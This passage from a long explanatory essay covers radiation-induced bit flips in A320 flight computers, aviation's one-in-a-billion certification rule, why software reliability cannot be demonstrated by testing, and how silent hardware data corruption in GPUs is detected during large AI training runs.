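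Airbus has not published what L104 changed. Its notice lists the software as part of its "Safety Beyond Standard" programme, and a FlightGlobal article that Ladkin linked to connects the update with protection against loss of control in flight. If so, the update introduced a new way to fail while adding a safeguard.

A rough calculation shows that a particle could plausibly have exposed such a weakness. In 1992, IBM measured about 1.4 flips per bit in a trillion hours at sea level. Agiakatsikas and colleagues estimated that their chip would suffer about 500 times as many upsets at 40,000 feet. Applying that ratio to IBM's rate gives about 700 flips per bit in a trillion hours. If 6,000 aircraft each fly ten hours a day, a given bit would flip somewhere in the fleet about once every 65 years. If a thousand bits were equally critical, one of them would flip about every 24 days. The ELAC's memory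 may be more or less sensitive than IBM's chips, so this shows only that the explanation is credible.

The most specific explanation is a guess by Dewi Daniels, a British software engineer who helped write the main standard for aircraft software. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) suspects that L104 introduced functions which the other channel did not cross-check, and that its programmers did not protect the critical data well enough. This would explain why the older software is safe on the same hardware, but so would other differences between the two versions.

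### Three copies, one of them inverted

Daniels had dealt with the same problem in the early 2000s, when he worked on the landing gear software for the Airbus A380. The main protection was redundant equipment, but EASA also required protection in the software. His team identified the critical data and stored three copies of each value, one with every bit inverted.

With the boiler's limit of 100, the first two copies would be 01100100 and the third 10011011. Before using the limit, the program inverts the third copy and compares all three. If a particle has changed the first copy to 11100100, or 228, the other two still give 100. The program uses 100, repairs the first copy and records the event. The Camry stored only two copies, so its software could detect an error but not repair it.

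The inverted copy helps when one fault affects all three copies in the same way. If a fault set all three memory locations to zero, three ordinary copies would agree on a limit of 0 and the program would not detect the error. With one copy inverted, the program reads 0, 0 and 255. A majority vote would still choose the wrong value, 0. But the three stored patterns are identical, which cannot happen when the data are intact, so a programmer can make the program treat this as a memory failure and use a safe value.

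Storing three copies of data, like using error-correcting memory, protects the data only while they are stored. Programmers must also recognise which data are critical. Toyota's protection fell short in this respect if Barr was right about the operating system's task data.

Regulators and industry bodies have published advice on all this for years. Daniels lists an EASA memorandum on certification from 2018, an EASA safety bulletin that the agency revised in 2021, and an FAA report on protective techniques from 2016. The most detailed advice for programmers that he cites is a discussion paper in DO-248C, a 2011 companion to the aircraft software standard. Besides parity, checksums, watchdogs and triple copies, it recommends habits such as these:

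- Rewrite the registers that configure a processor at frequent intervals. This would have cured Driscoll's bus chip.
- Keep constants in read-only memory.
- Avoid tests for exact equality. A loop that stops when a counter equals 10 will run on if a flip turns 9 into 13, while one that stops at 10 or more will not.
- Repeat a failed self-test before acting on it, since a transient fault may have caused the first result.

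Airliners generally do not use the radiation-hardened chips found in many spacecraft, because those chips are bigger, heavier and slower and need more power. Airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but it does not protect the registers and other storage inside the processor. Because L104 caused trouble so quickly, Daniels infers that particle strikes are fairly common at altitude and that most aircraft systems tolerate them. His team's A380 software counted corrupted values in service. The totals would be the best test of his inference, but he does not know them.

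### What triggered the JetBlue upset

Airbus and the authorities have described the cause in different terms. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July 2026 and allowed later versions of the ELAC, but it did not settle what the cause was.

| Source | Date | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus, notice to airlines | 28 November 2025 | ELAC B with L104 is vulnerable to solar flares |
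| EASA, emergency directive | 28 November 2025 | An ELAC malfunction is a "possible contributing factor" |
| NTSB, preliminary report | January 2026 | ELAC software design is a "possible contributing factor" |
| EASA, replacement directive | 8 July 2026 | Same wording as in November 2025 |

Only Airbus (2025) mentions the Sun, telling the press that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data" on which the flight controls depend. But according to SIDC, no burst of solar protons was under way on 30 October, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more plausible trigger. That would make the weakness more worrying, because cosmic rays reach aircraft on every flight, while strong solar storms are rare.

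The evidence for a particle strike is indirect. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out everything except a particle strike. The conclusion again rests on elimination, and no outside body has published a check of Airbus's work. A working paper from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, omits the word "possible" and calls the ELAC malfunction a contributing factor. It cites Airbus's notice for both solar flares and cosmic radiation, although the original notice mentions only solar flares.

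The French notice, which relays preliminary American data, adds that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover", when control passed from one computer to the other. A switchover is compatible with the radiation theory, although some commentators treat the two as rival explanations. A particle could have caused the fault in ELAC 2 that led to the switchover, and the elevators could have moved before or during the handover. An ordinary software bug, rather than a particle, could also have made the switchover go wrong.

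Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the ELAC. According to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*, they allege that JetBlue knew of a "reoccurring autopilot glitch" in these computers that caused uncommanded pitch changes. If they prove this, a recurring defect would become more likely than a single chance strike. They also allege that the design is defective and seek more than $75,000 in a Tampa court, according to Aviation A2Z's *JetBlue Passengers Sue Airbus After A320 Suddenly Loses Altitude* (2026). None of the three companies had publicly responded when that article was published.

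Thales has said that the function in question relied on software outside its responsibility, according to a Reuters report that Ladkin relayed in a message Daniels (2025) quoted on the mailing list. The NTSB has examined the ELACs at a Thales site in France and sent other components to their makers. Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German manufacturer of inertial sensors, is also advising the investigation, so the NTSB may be looking beyond the ELAC. The investigation was still open in May 2026, according to Daniels, and Airbus had released nothing further.

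### Solar storms and many computers at once

Even if the Sun did not cause the JetBlue upset, a solar storm can raise the risk in every computer on many aircraft at once. On 11 November 2025, twelve days after flight 1230, a solar eruption raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level, the highest in almost 20 years. According to SIDC, the storm was only a fraction as strong as one in February 1956. Far stronger storms, known as Miyake events, occur once every 1,000 to 10,000 years.

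A storm makes every computer more likely to fail, but each one still fails or survives independently of the others. This differs from the common cause in the beta-factor model, which breaks every unit at once. Suppose a computer has a one in a million chance of failing in an ordinary hour, and that once in a million hours, or about 114 years, a storm makes this chance a hundred times higher for an hour. During that hour, the chance that two computers both fail is 10,000 times higher than usual, and the chance that three all fail is a million times higher.

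| Redundant computers | Chance that all fail in an ordinary hour | Chance that all fail in a storm hour | Share of long-run risk from storms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 1% |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹² | 50% |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 99% |

The storm adds little to the risk with a single computer, but it accounts for almost all the risk with four. Each added computer still lowers the risk in a storm hour by a factor of 10,000. However, an engineer who measured the failure rate of single computers over several ordinary years and multiplied the results would underestimate the risk for four computers by a factor of about 100.

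The University of Surrey's figure of 60 flips per hour per gigabyte at the peak of the November storm can be used to estimate the effect on a whole fleet. Suppose again that each aircraft had a thousand critical, unprotected bits, and that 2,000 of the 6,000 aircraft with L104 were in the air. The chance of at least one upset among them in an hour at that level would have been about 1.5 per cent. In a storm a hundred times stronger, one or two aircraft an hour would probably suffer an upset, and air traffic controllers might have to handle several emergencies while the storm was also affecting their own equipment.

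## Aviation's one-in-a-billion rule and whether compliance can be shown

When Airbus recalled the A320 software in 2025, it warned that the elevators could, in the worst case, overload the aircraft's structure. Regulators allow a failure that could destroy a large aircraft only if it is "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per flight hour. Manufacturers can calculate a figure that low by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate parts, but they can't confirm it by testing, because the tests would take hundreds of thousands of years. Large aircraft nevertheless have a very good safety record, though it is unclear how much the one-in-a-billion rule contributed to it.

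### What the rule requires

The rule is section 25.1309 of the American code for large aircraft, which requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The current wording is in FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) and took effect in September 2024. Section 25.1309 of the European code has the same two requirements, and the FAA revised its version partly to match.

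The rule defines an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody expects to occur during the operational life of all aircraft of a given type. The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the accompanying guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), not the rule itself. The guidance also gives looser limits for less severe failures. The limits are approximate, and a calculated figure up to three times the limit for catastrophic failures can still pass.

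| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The ban on single failures is a separate requirement, and no calculation can replace it. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The FAA also treats a set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If one power supply feeds two computers and losing both would be catastrophic, the rule forbids the design, even if the beta-factor model gives a tiny probability of losing both.

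The one-in-a-billion rule has exceptions. Regulators can disregard a failure if any experienced engineer would agree that it simply would not happen, but a manufacturer may not argue this with a probability calculation. Other rules cover some dangers, such as a bursting engine rotor.

### Where the number came from

British regulators worked out the one-in-a-billion figure from accident statistics, beginning with the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history, they estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all catastrophic system failures together to occur less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each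 an equal share of one in a billion flight hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. The earlier A320 estimate assumed 6,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day, or about 22 million hours a year in total. With 100 failure conditions exactly at the limit, that fleet would have about two catastrophic system failures a year. Even one condition at the limit would have a nearly even chance of occurring at least once in 30 years if the fleet kept flying that much. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, which defines such an event as one not expected during the life of the aircraft type.

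The FAA says the numbers are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows the failure can occur.

### How a fault tree produces the number

Engineers usually calculate the probability with a fault tree. They start with the accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of failures that must occur together, then add the probabilities of the combinations that could each cause the accident. Adding is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

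Suppose a computer calculates the elevator command, and a monitor disconnects the computer if the command is dangerous. An accident requires both a dangerous command and a broken monitor. The computer gives a dangerous command once in a million hours. The monitor also breaks once in a million hours, but nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 1,000 hours. Just before a test, the chance that the monitor is broken is therefore

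0.000001 × 1,000 = 0.001.

Multiplying this by the rate of dangerous commands gives 0.000001 × 0.001, or one in a billion per hour. If mechanics tested the monitor every 2,000 hours instead, the result would double.

The multiplication assumes that whatever makes the computer fail has no effect on the monitor. Suppose one dangerous command in a hundred comes from a voltage surge that also disables the monitor. These surges would add one accident in 100 million hours, which is ten times the limit, and a second monitor on the same power supply would not help.

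The FAA recommends three kinds of study to look for such connections. The first examines equipment installed close together, the second outside events such as fires, bird strikes and burst tyres, and the third shared mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. Engineers can remove the connections these studies find, but the studies don't measure how much dependence remains.

The FAA's guidance includes a worked example with seven combinations of failures. Their probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight of two and a half hours, or 0.9 in a billion per hour, which is just within the limit. Three of the seven combinations still break the rule because it has separate limits for latent failures.

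Those limits apply when two failures together can be catastrophic and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight. For each failure that could complete the accident, the total probability of the hidden failures paired with it must be no more than 1 in 1,000. The designer must also show that, once a hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. One combination in the example has a probability well under one in a billion per hour, but it fails the first limit because its hidden fault has a probability of 4 in 1,000. The limits stop designers from relying on one extremely reliable part to compensate for a backup that may have been broken for months.

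The tree has no branch for programming mistakes. The FAA distinguishes errors, such as mistakes in a specification or a program, from failures. It deals with errors through "development assurance", which requires developers to specify, review and test a program more rigorously if a malfunction would have worse consequences. The flaw in the Qantas aircraft's filter would therefore have added nothing to the calculated probability. Mistakes by pilots and mechanics have no probability in the tree either, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate one.

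### What failure-free hours can prove

A manufacturer might hope to check the calculated figure by running the equipment and waiting for failures. If a unit has a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/T.

After 3,000 hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one per thousand hours. Showing that it is below one per billion hours takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one unit. A single failure during the test increases the required test time by more than half.

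Testing a thousand units at once would still take 340 years. The fleet of 6,000 aircraft would need about 137 years, longer than any airliner has stayed in service. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when Australian investigators reported on the Qantas accident. Even if a particular failure had never occurred in that time, the upper bound on its rate would be about one in 9 million hours, over a hundred times the limit.

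Fault trees offer a way around this problem for hardware. Showing that a part fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours of testing, which a manufacturer can do in a couple of months with a few hundred units. Engineers can then multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts to get a much smaller figure. How far that figure can be trusted depends on how well the manufacturer has separated the parts.

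### Why testing fails for software

Software doesn't wear out, and a given program is either right or wrong for a given input. But the inputs that trigger its mistakes arrive unpredictably, so engineers can describe its failures with a rate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli asked whether anyone could measure that rate for software on which lives depend.

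The two NASA researchers used a target of a one in a billion chance of failure in ten hours, which is ten times stricter than aviation's limit. One copy of a program that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested together would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Even then, one failure would be too small a sample to estimate the true rate with much precision.

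An engineer might predict a program's final reliability from how quickly it improves as programmers repeatedly test it and fix the bugs they find. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after one bug had been removed, and on 0.08 per cent after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections. But bugs become harder to find as the program improves, and at ten inputs a second the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The prediction also relies on a trend measured over six bugs continuing for another 17.

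Testing can succeed when a program handles few inputs and a computer can check each one quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only about 1.3 years. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Flight controls are poorly suited to this kind of testing because they typically process ten or more inputs a second and each output depends partly on what came before.

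Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with what an engineer believed beforehand. If the engineer starts with no particular view of the failure rate, a program that has run for T hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another T hours. To conclude from a thousand hours without failure that the program will run for a billion, the engineer needs to have had strong reasons to believe it before the test.

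Those reasons would have to come from elsewhere, such as careful development, mathematical proofs or the record of earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini thought all of these useful but did not think anyone could show that they justified a figure like one in a billion. A proof, for example, can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong.

### Separately written programs

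Another possible solution is to apply triple modular redundancy to programs by having three teams each write their own version. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, the majority vote is wrong about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours, compared with about one in 280 hours for a single version.

Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the calculation shows only that the probability of the system failing in a given hour is between zero and about 1 per cent. To narrow this range, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and showing that this is rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system.

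A long test without joint failures can even mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, any two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose shared mistakes make them do so once in 10 million hours. A 100-year test would have only about an 8 per cent chance of revealing this, and an engineer who took the clean result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

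John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After a program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a reference program.

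The programs were individually quite good. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent. If they had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed on the same input at most about 170 times, but this happened 1,255 times. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Using separate teams can't prevent shared failures if part of the problem is hard for everyone.

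Voting still reduced errors in Knight and Leveson's data. A majority vote among three programs was wrong on about 37 inputs in a million on average, compared with about 700 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, but it would have been several hundredfold if the programs had failed independently.

Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered the method, criticised the experiment along with colleagues in Los Angeles. They argued that students had written the programs without the strict development rules the method requires, so the results did not show what professional teams could achieve. Knight and Leveson (1990) answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the programmers had worked separately and that some had considerable experience. Knight and Leveson added that they had set out to test only the assumption of independence, not to judge the whole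 method.

The critics have a point that better specifications and stricter rules could well reduce shared mistakes, and so the size of the effect, but a reduction is not enough to justify assuming independence. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the main result. They add that any such experiment has to use programs that fail often enough to produce data, so it can show that independence is false for fairly unreliable programs but never that it holds for extremely reliable ones.

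### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A calculated probability of one in a billion is correct only if the analysis behind it is sound. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what follows from this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were mainly interested in claims that particle accelerators could not cause a global disaster, but their argument applies to any very small calculated risk. The full probability of an accident has two parts:

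P(accident) = P(accident if the analysis is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

A safety report normally gives only the probability of an accident if the analysis is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion per hour, that the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and that the accident rate would be 1 in 100,000 per hour if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds 0.001 × 0.00001, or ten in a billion per hour, which brings the total to about eleven times the reported figure.

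Adding backups to the calculation barely changes this total. If they reduce the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total only falls from eleven in a billion to about ten. This is the same kind of floor as in the beta-factor model, with a mistake in the analysis as the common cause. To lower the floor, the manufacturer has to make serious mistakes less likely or make the aircraft safer when the analysis contains one.

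Both inputs to the second part are guesses. The three authors used the rate at which journals retract scientific papers as a rough guide to how often published analyses are wrong, but aircraft safety assessments go through different checks. Many flawed analyses also describe safe designs. The argument therefore shows that a calculation alone can't justify confidence at the level of one in a billion, but not that aircraft are more dangerous than manufacturers calculate.

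Experience in service can reduce the second part. If a type has flown 28 million hours without a particular failure, a rate of 1 in 100,000 hours is no longer credible, because it would have produced about 280 failures. Even if the analysis was flawed, the rate is unlikely to be much above one in 10 million. Using that figure in the example gives 0.001 × 0.0000001, or a tenth of one in a billion, and the total falls to about 1.1 in a billion. A service record can therefore remove most of the worry about mistakes in the analysis even when it is far too short to prove a one-in-a-billion rate, but a new aircraft doesn't have such a record.

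### The case for the rule

The best evidence for the rule is how rarely airliners crash. Large jets now have fewer than one fatal accident per million flights from all causes, and system failures cause only some of these accidents. The FAA cites this record as its reason for leaving the rule's numbers unchanged since Concorde, saying that the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable".

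This record covers well over a billion flight hours, but they are spread across many designs and several decades. It is good evidence that the whole process of designing, certifying and maintaining aircraft works, but it can't show that any particular failure on a particular aircraft type meets the limit, or that the calculations are responsible for the record.

Defenders of the rule can reply that it never depended on calculation alone. The FAA describes the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement and generally considers a calculation by itself insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable. The single-failure ban and the requirements to isolate systems and warn the crew of failures apply even if the calculated probabilities are badly wrong. These measures also reduce the harm from a flawed analysis, because an aircraft that can survive the loss of any one part will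 survive many failures that nobody predicted.

I find this defence fairly convincing for hardware.

 It is weaker for software, because isolating computers from one another doesn't remove a mistake in a program that they all run.

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators judge technology, explains the record differently. In *Trust and Technology* (2010) he argues that regulators can't assess a complex aircraft directly, so they largely assess the people who build it. Engineers employed by the manufacturer do much of the detailed checking on the regulator's behalf. The regulator has to decide whether these people are competent and honest, and the formal calculations make that judgement look more objective than it is.

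Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that airliners became reliable mainly because manufacturers changed them slowly. New types keep most of the features of their predecessors, which have flown for millions of hours, and investigators study each accident so that engineers can correct its cause. On this account, engineers know an airliner is reliable because very similar ones have been, and they could not have established this in advance through tests and calculations. Other industries that lack aviation's long experience with similar designs can't get the same assurance by copying its paperwork.

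Downer's account fits the arithmetic well, since service experience is the only evidence here that comes near the required number of hours. The calculations can still be useful, because a fault tree can reveal a shared power supply or a monitor that mechanics test too rarely, even if nobody believes the final figure.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a small change to a familiar design can avoid the rule's strictest requirements. Boeing added MCAS, a function that could push the nose down in response to a single angle-of-attack sensor. False readings from that sensor contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) explains that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, not catastrophic, because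 it assumed that pilots would quickly counteract it. The ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, so it did not apply to MCAS.

A more precise failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected that assumption. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to check with pilots and human-factors specialists that crews will recognise a failure and can respond in time. If not, the manufacturer has to consider what happens to the aircraft without the crew's help, and change the system or the crew's task where necessary.

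## Processors that compute wrongly during AI training

Each elevator computer on an A320 has two processors that calculate the same command and compare their answers. AI developers train large models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. Doing all the arithmetic twice would roughly double the cost, so developers normally don't use a second GPU to check each GPU's work. Some GPUs that passed their tests have defects that occasionally make them return wrong numbers without raising an alarm.

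In 2021 Google and Meta each reported that some processors in their data centres silently computed wrong results. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that those reports concerned CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary servers. Large training runs later exposed the same problem in GPUs. In its 2024 report on Llama 3, a language model trained on 16,000 GPUs, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, according to Tyagi and colleagues. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models.

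Two studies from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, give much more detail. Its engineers and their university colleagues published both in July 2026.

### How one wrong number reaches the whole model

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In each training step, a forward pass computes the model's predictions for a batch of text, and a score called the loss measures how wrong they are. A backward pass then computes a gradient for each parameter, which shows how changing that parameter would change the loss. The training program uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Most of this work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers.

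A large training run keeps many copies of the model on different groups of GPUs. Each copy processes different text, and the program averages their gradients before it adjusts the parameters. One wrong gradient therefore makes every copy wrong in the same way, and the copies still match. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that comparing the copies' parameters afterwards does not address this kind of error.

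### Why a defective GPU passes its tests

Error-correcting memory protects stored numbers, but the circuits that do the arithmetic have fewer built-in checks. Tung and colleagues simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates to see what defects in those circuits do. They fixed one signal at a time at 0 or 1 and ran 63 short programs. About 25,000 combinations of fault and program gave wrong results without an alarm, while 28,000 made the hardware report an error or the program hang.

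Half of the silently wrong values were zeros, often because a fault had stopped a calculation from running and left its output memory empty. Nearly all the rest were ordinary numbers. Only 1.01 per cent were infinity or NaN ("not a number", the value a computer returns for something like zero divided by zero). Training programs often check for these two values, and the researchers conclude that such checks may catch only a small share of silent corruption. But the 1.01 per cent is a share of wrong values, not of faults, and each silent case produced about 24,000 wrong values on average. A single NaN among them would trigger a check, so the checks may catch considerably more than 1 per cent of faults.

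The simulation also shows why one test program is not enough. A typical program's inputs could not have exposed a fault at 78 per cent of the 6,925 locations sampled.

Real defects are harder still to trigger. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. They looked more closely at four that made mistakes in matrix multiplication, testing each in six number formats. Each GPU failed in at least one format, but none failed in the two 16-bit formats, one of which, bfloat16, is standard in AI training. A test in those formats alone would have missed all four defective GPUs. In another experiment, which varied the size of the input numbers, one GPU failed in a 32-bit format only when its inputs fell within certain ranges.

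Some defects also appear very rarely. When the researchers repeated the workload that had exposed a defect, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. A test that runs such a workload a million times has about a 1 per cent chance of catching the rarest of these defects.

The defective GPUs showed no other sign of a fault. Their temperatures, clock speeds, performance counters and error registers looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors that the error-correcting code reported was unrelated to the wrong results. The table shows what share of the confirmed defective GPUs each detection method found.

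| Method | Share of defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and gradients during training | 25% |
| Checking the training program's internal values against calculated limits | 50% |

The best of the three offline tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that their own system found all of them, but ByteDance had used that system to identify the defective GPUs in the first place. When the researchers injected faults, the system found 91 per cent of them.

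Testing GPUs only before they enter service would miss most defects. A quarter of the defects showed up in tests before deployment, another quarter within two months of it, a tenth within six months and 40 per cent after around a year. Zheng and colleagues attribute the late defects to ageing. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits, and the error rate usually rose once a GPU had started to fail. But the dates show only when somebody first noticed a wrong result. Some of the late defects may have been present from the start but gone unnoticed until a training job happened to use the numbers that triggered them.

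### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

The second ByteDance study, *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), introduced a monitoring system called AEGIS that checks GPUs during training. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents of silent data corruption on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days, which is close to Google's estimate for Gemini.

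Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as a loss value of NaN. The other 15 would probably have gone unnoticed without AEGIS. Thirteen incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second, which fits the researchers' explanation that removing faulty GPUs made the fleet more reliable.

The true number of incidents may be higher. To keep the slowdown below 1 per cent, AEGIS applied its slower checks only to a sample of the calculations. It also left out some parts of the model, and the engineers found one more faulty GPU in one of them. They looked for others by repeating whole training jobs and investigating unexplained crashes, but found none.

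Lei and colleagues ran standard diagnostic tests on eight machines with known defects, and the tests identified two of them as defective. Earlier ByteDance figures put the detection rate of such tests at about 70 per cent. The difference is probably due to selection, since all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before entering service.

The researchers trained a small language model 50 times on one GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct answer was about −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned a number close to zero, a large number with the opposite sign, or infinity. An ordinary check for special values would have caught only the infinity.

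Lei and colleagues estimate this GPU's error rate at 2 in a billion, but they do not say a billion of what. It can't be the share of the 920,000 repetitions that went wrong, because even one error in that many would be about one in a million. It may be the share of individual numbers in the output, since one matrix multiplication can produce millions of them. The figure comes from one calculation on one defective GPU, so it does not measure how often GPUs in general make mistakes.

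### Checking a matrix product with sums

AEGIS checks matrix multiplication with a checksum. Suppose a GPU has to multiply these two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where the semicolon separates the rows.

The correct product is [19 22; 43 50]. The check compares two ways of calculating the sum of each row:

1. Add up the rows of the product. This gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93.
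2. Add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiply A by these two sums. This gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a defective GPU returns −50 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to −7 instead of 93, which shows that the row contains an error. The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while checking the result takes about 17 million. Like the simple checksums used for stored data, the check can miss two errors in the same row that cancel out.

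Rounding makes the check harder to use in AI training. The bfloat16 format keeps only two or three significant digits, so the two sums usually differ slightly even when the GPU is working correctly. In a long row, these rounding differences can be larger than the effect of a real fault. Modern GPUs add the products inside the chip in a 32-bit format with about seven digits and round to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS takes its sums before that rounding. In tests with injected errors, this method detected almost all errors of a size that the check on rounded results mostly missed. The check on rounded results matched that detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

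A difference between the sums suggests a fault but does not prove one. AEGIS compares the difference with a threshold that adjusts to recent differences. If the difference exceeds the threshold, AEGIS saves the suspicious row. It repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU is waiting for data, and reports a fault only if the results differ in at least one bit.

Lei and colleagues found a similar check for attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words. Attention calculates weighted averages, and the weights in each average add up to 1. In the backward pass, the program uses the same weights to divide up each gradient. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 divide a gradient of 6 into 3, 1.8 and 1.2, which add up to 6 again. In matrix form, if P contains the weights, dO the incoming gradients and dV the divided ones, then

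dV = PᵀdO, so 1ᵀdV = (1ᵀPᵀ)dO = 1ᵀdO.

Multiplying by 1ᵀ, a row of ones, adds up each column, and the last step holds because each row of P adds up to 1. If the sums before and after the division differ by more than the expected rounding error, either the division or the weights are wrong. A single comparison that takes little computation can therefore expose errors from several earlier calculations.

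### Comparing a result with its recomputation

Training programs already do some calculations twice to save memory. They discard many of the intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. On a healthy GPU with fixed settings, both calculations give exactly the same bits.

AEGIS reduces each set of results to a short fingerprint and compares the two fingerprints. A fingerprint records whether the number of results with a 1 in each bit position is odd or even. This is the same parity check as before, applied to millions of numbers. AEGIS needs to check only the last result in a chain of calculations, because an earlier error normally changes everything after it. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents, partly because it covers more kinds of calculation than the checksums do.

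One of the 12 was a memory fault. The GPU stored a number in the forward pass and read it back with one bit changed in the backward pass. An error-correcting code should have repaired the flipped bit, but it reported no error. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that memory did not cause the errors in the GPUs they studied.

As with ordinary parity, an even number of flips in the same bit position leaves the fingerprint unchanged. This could matter because defects tend to produce regular patterns of errors. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a matrix unit whose wrong results mostly came in groups of four neighbouring numbers. In one of Tyagi and colleagues' simulated defects, all the wrong numbers in a patch had the same bit flipped. A defect that flipped the same bit in four neighbouring numbers would go undetected. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by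 adding a second fingerprint that also depends on each number's position.

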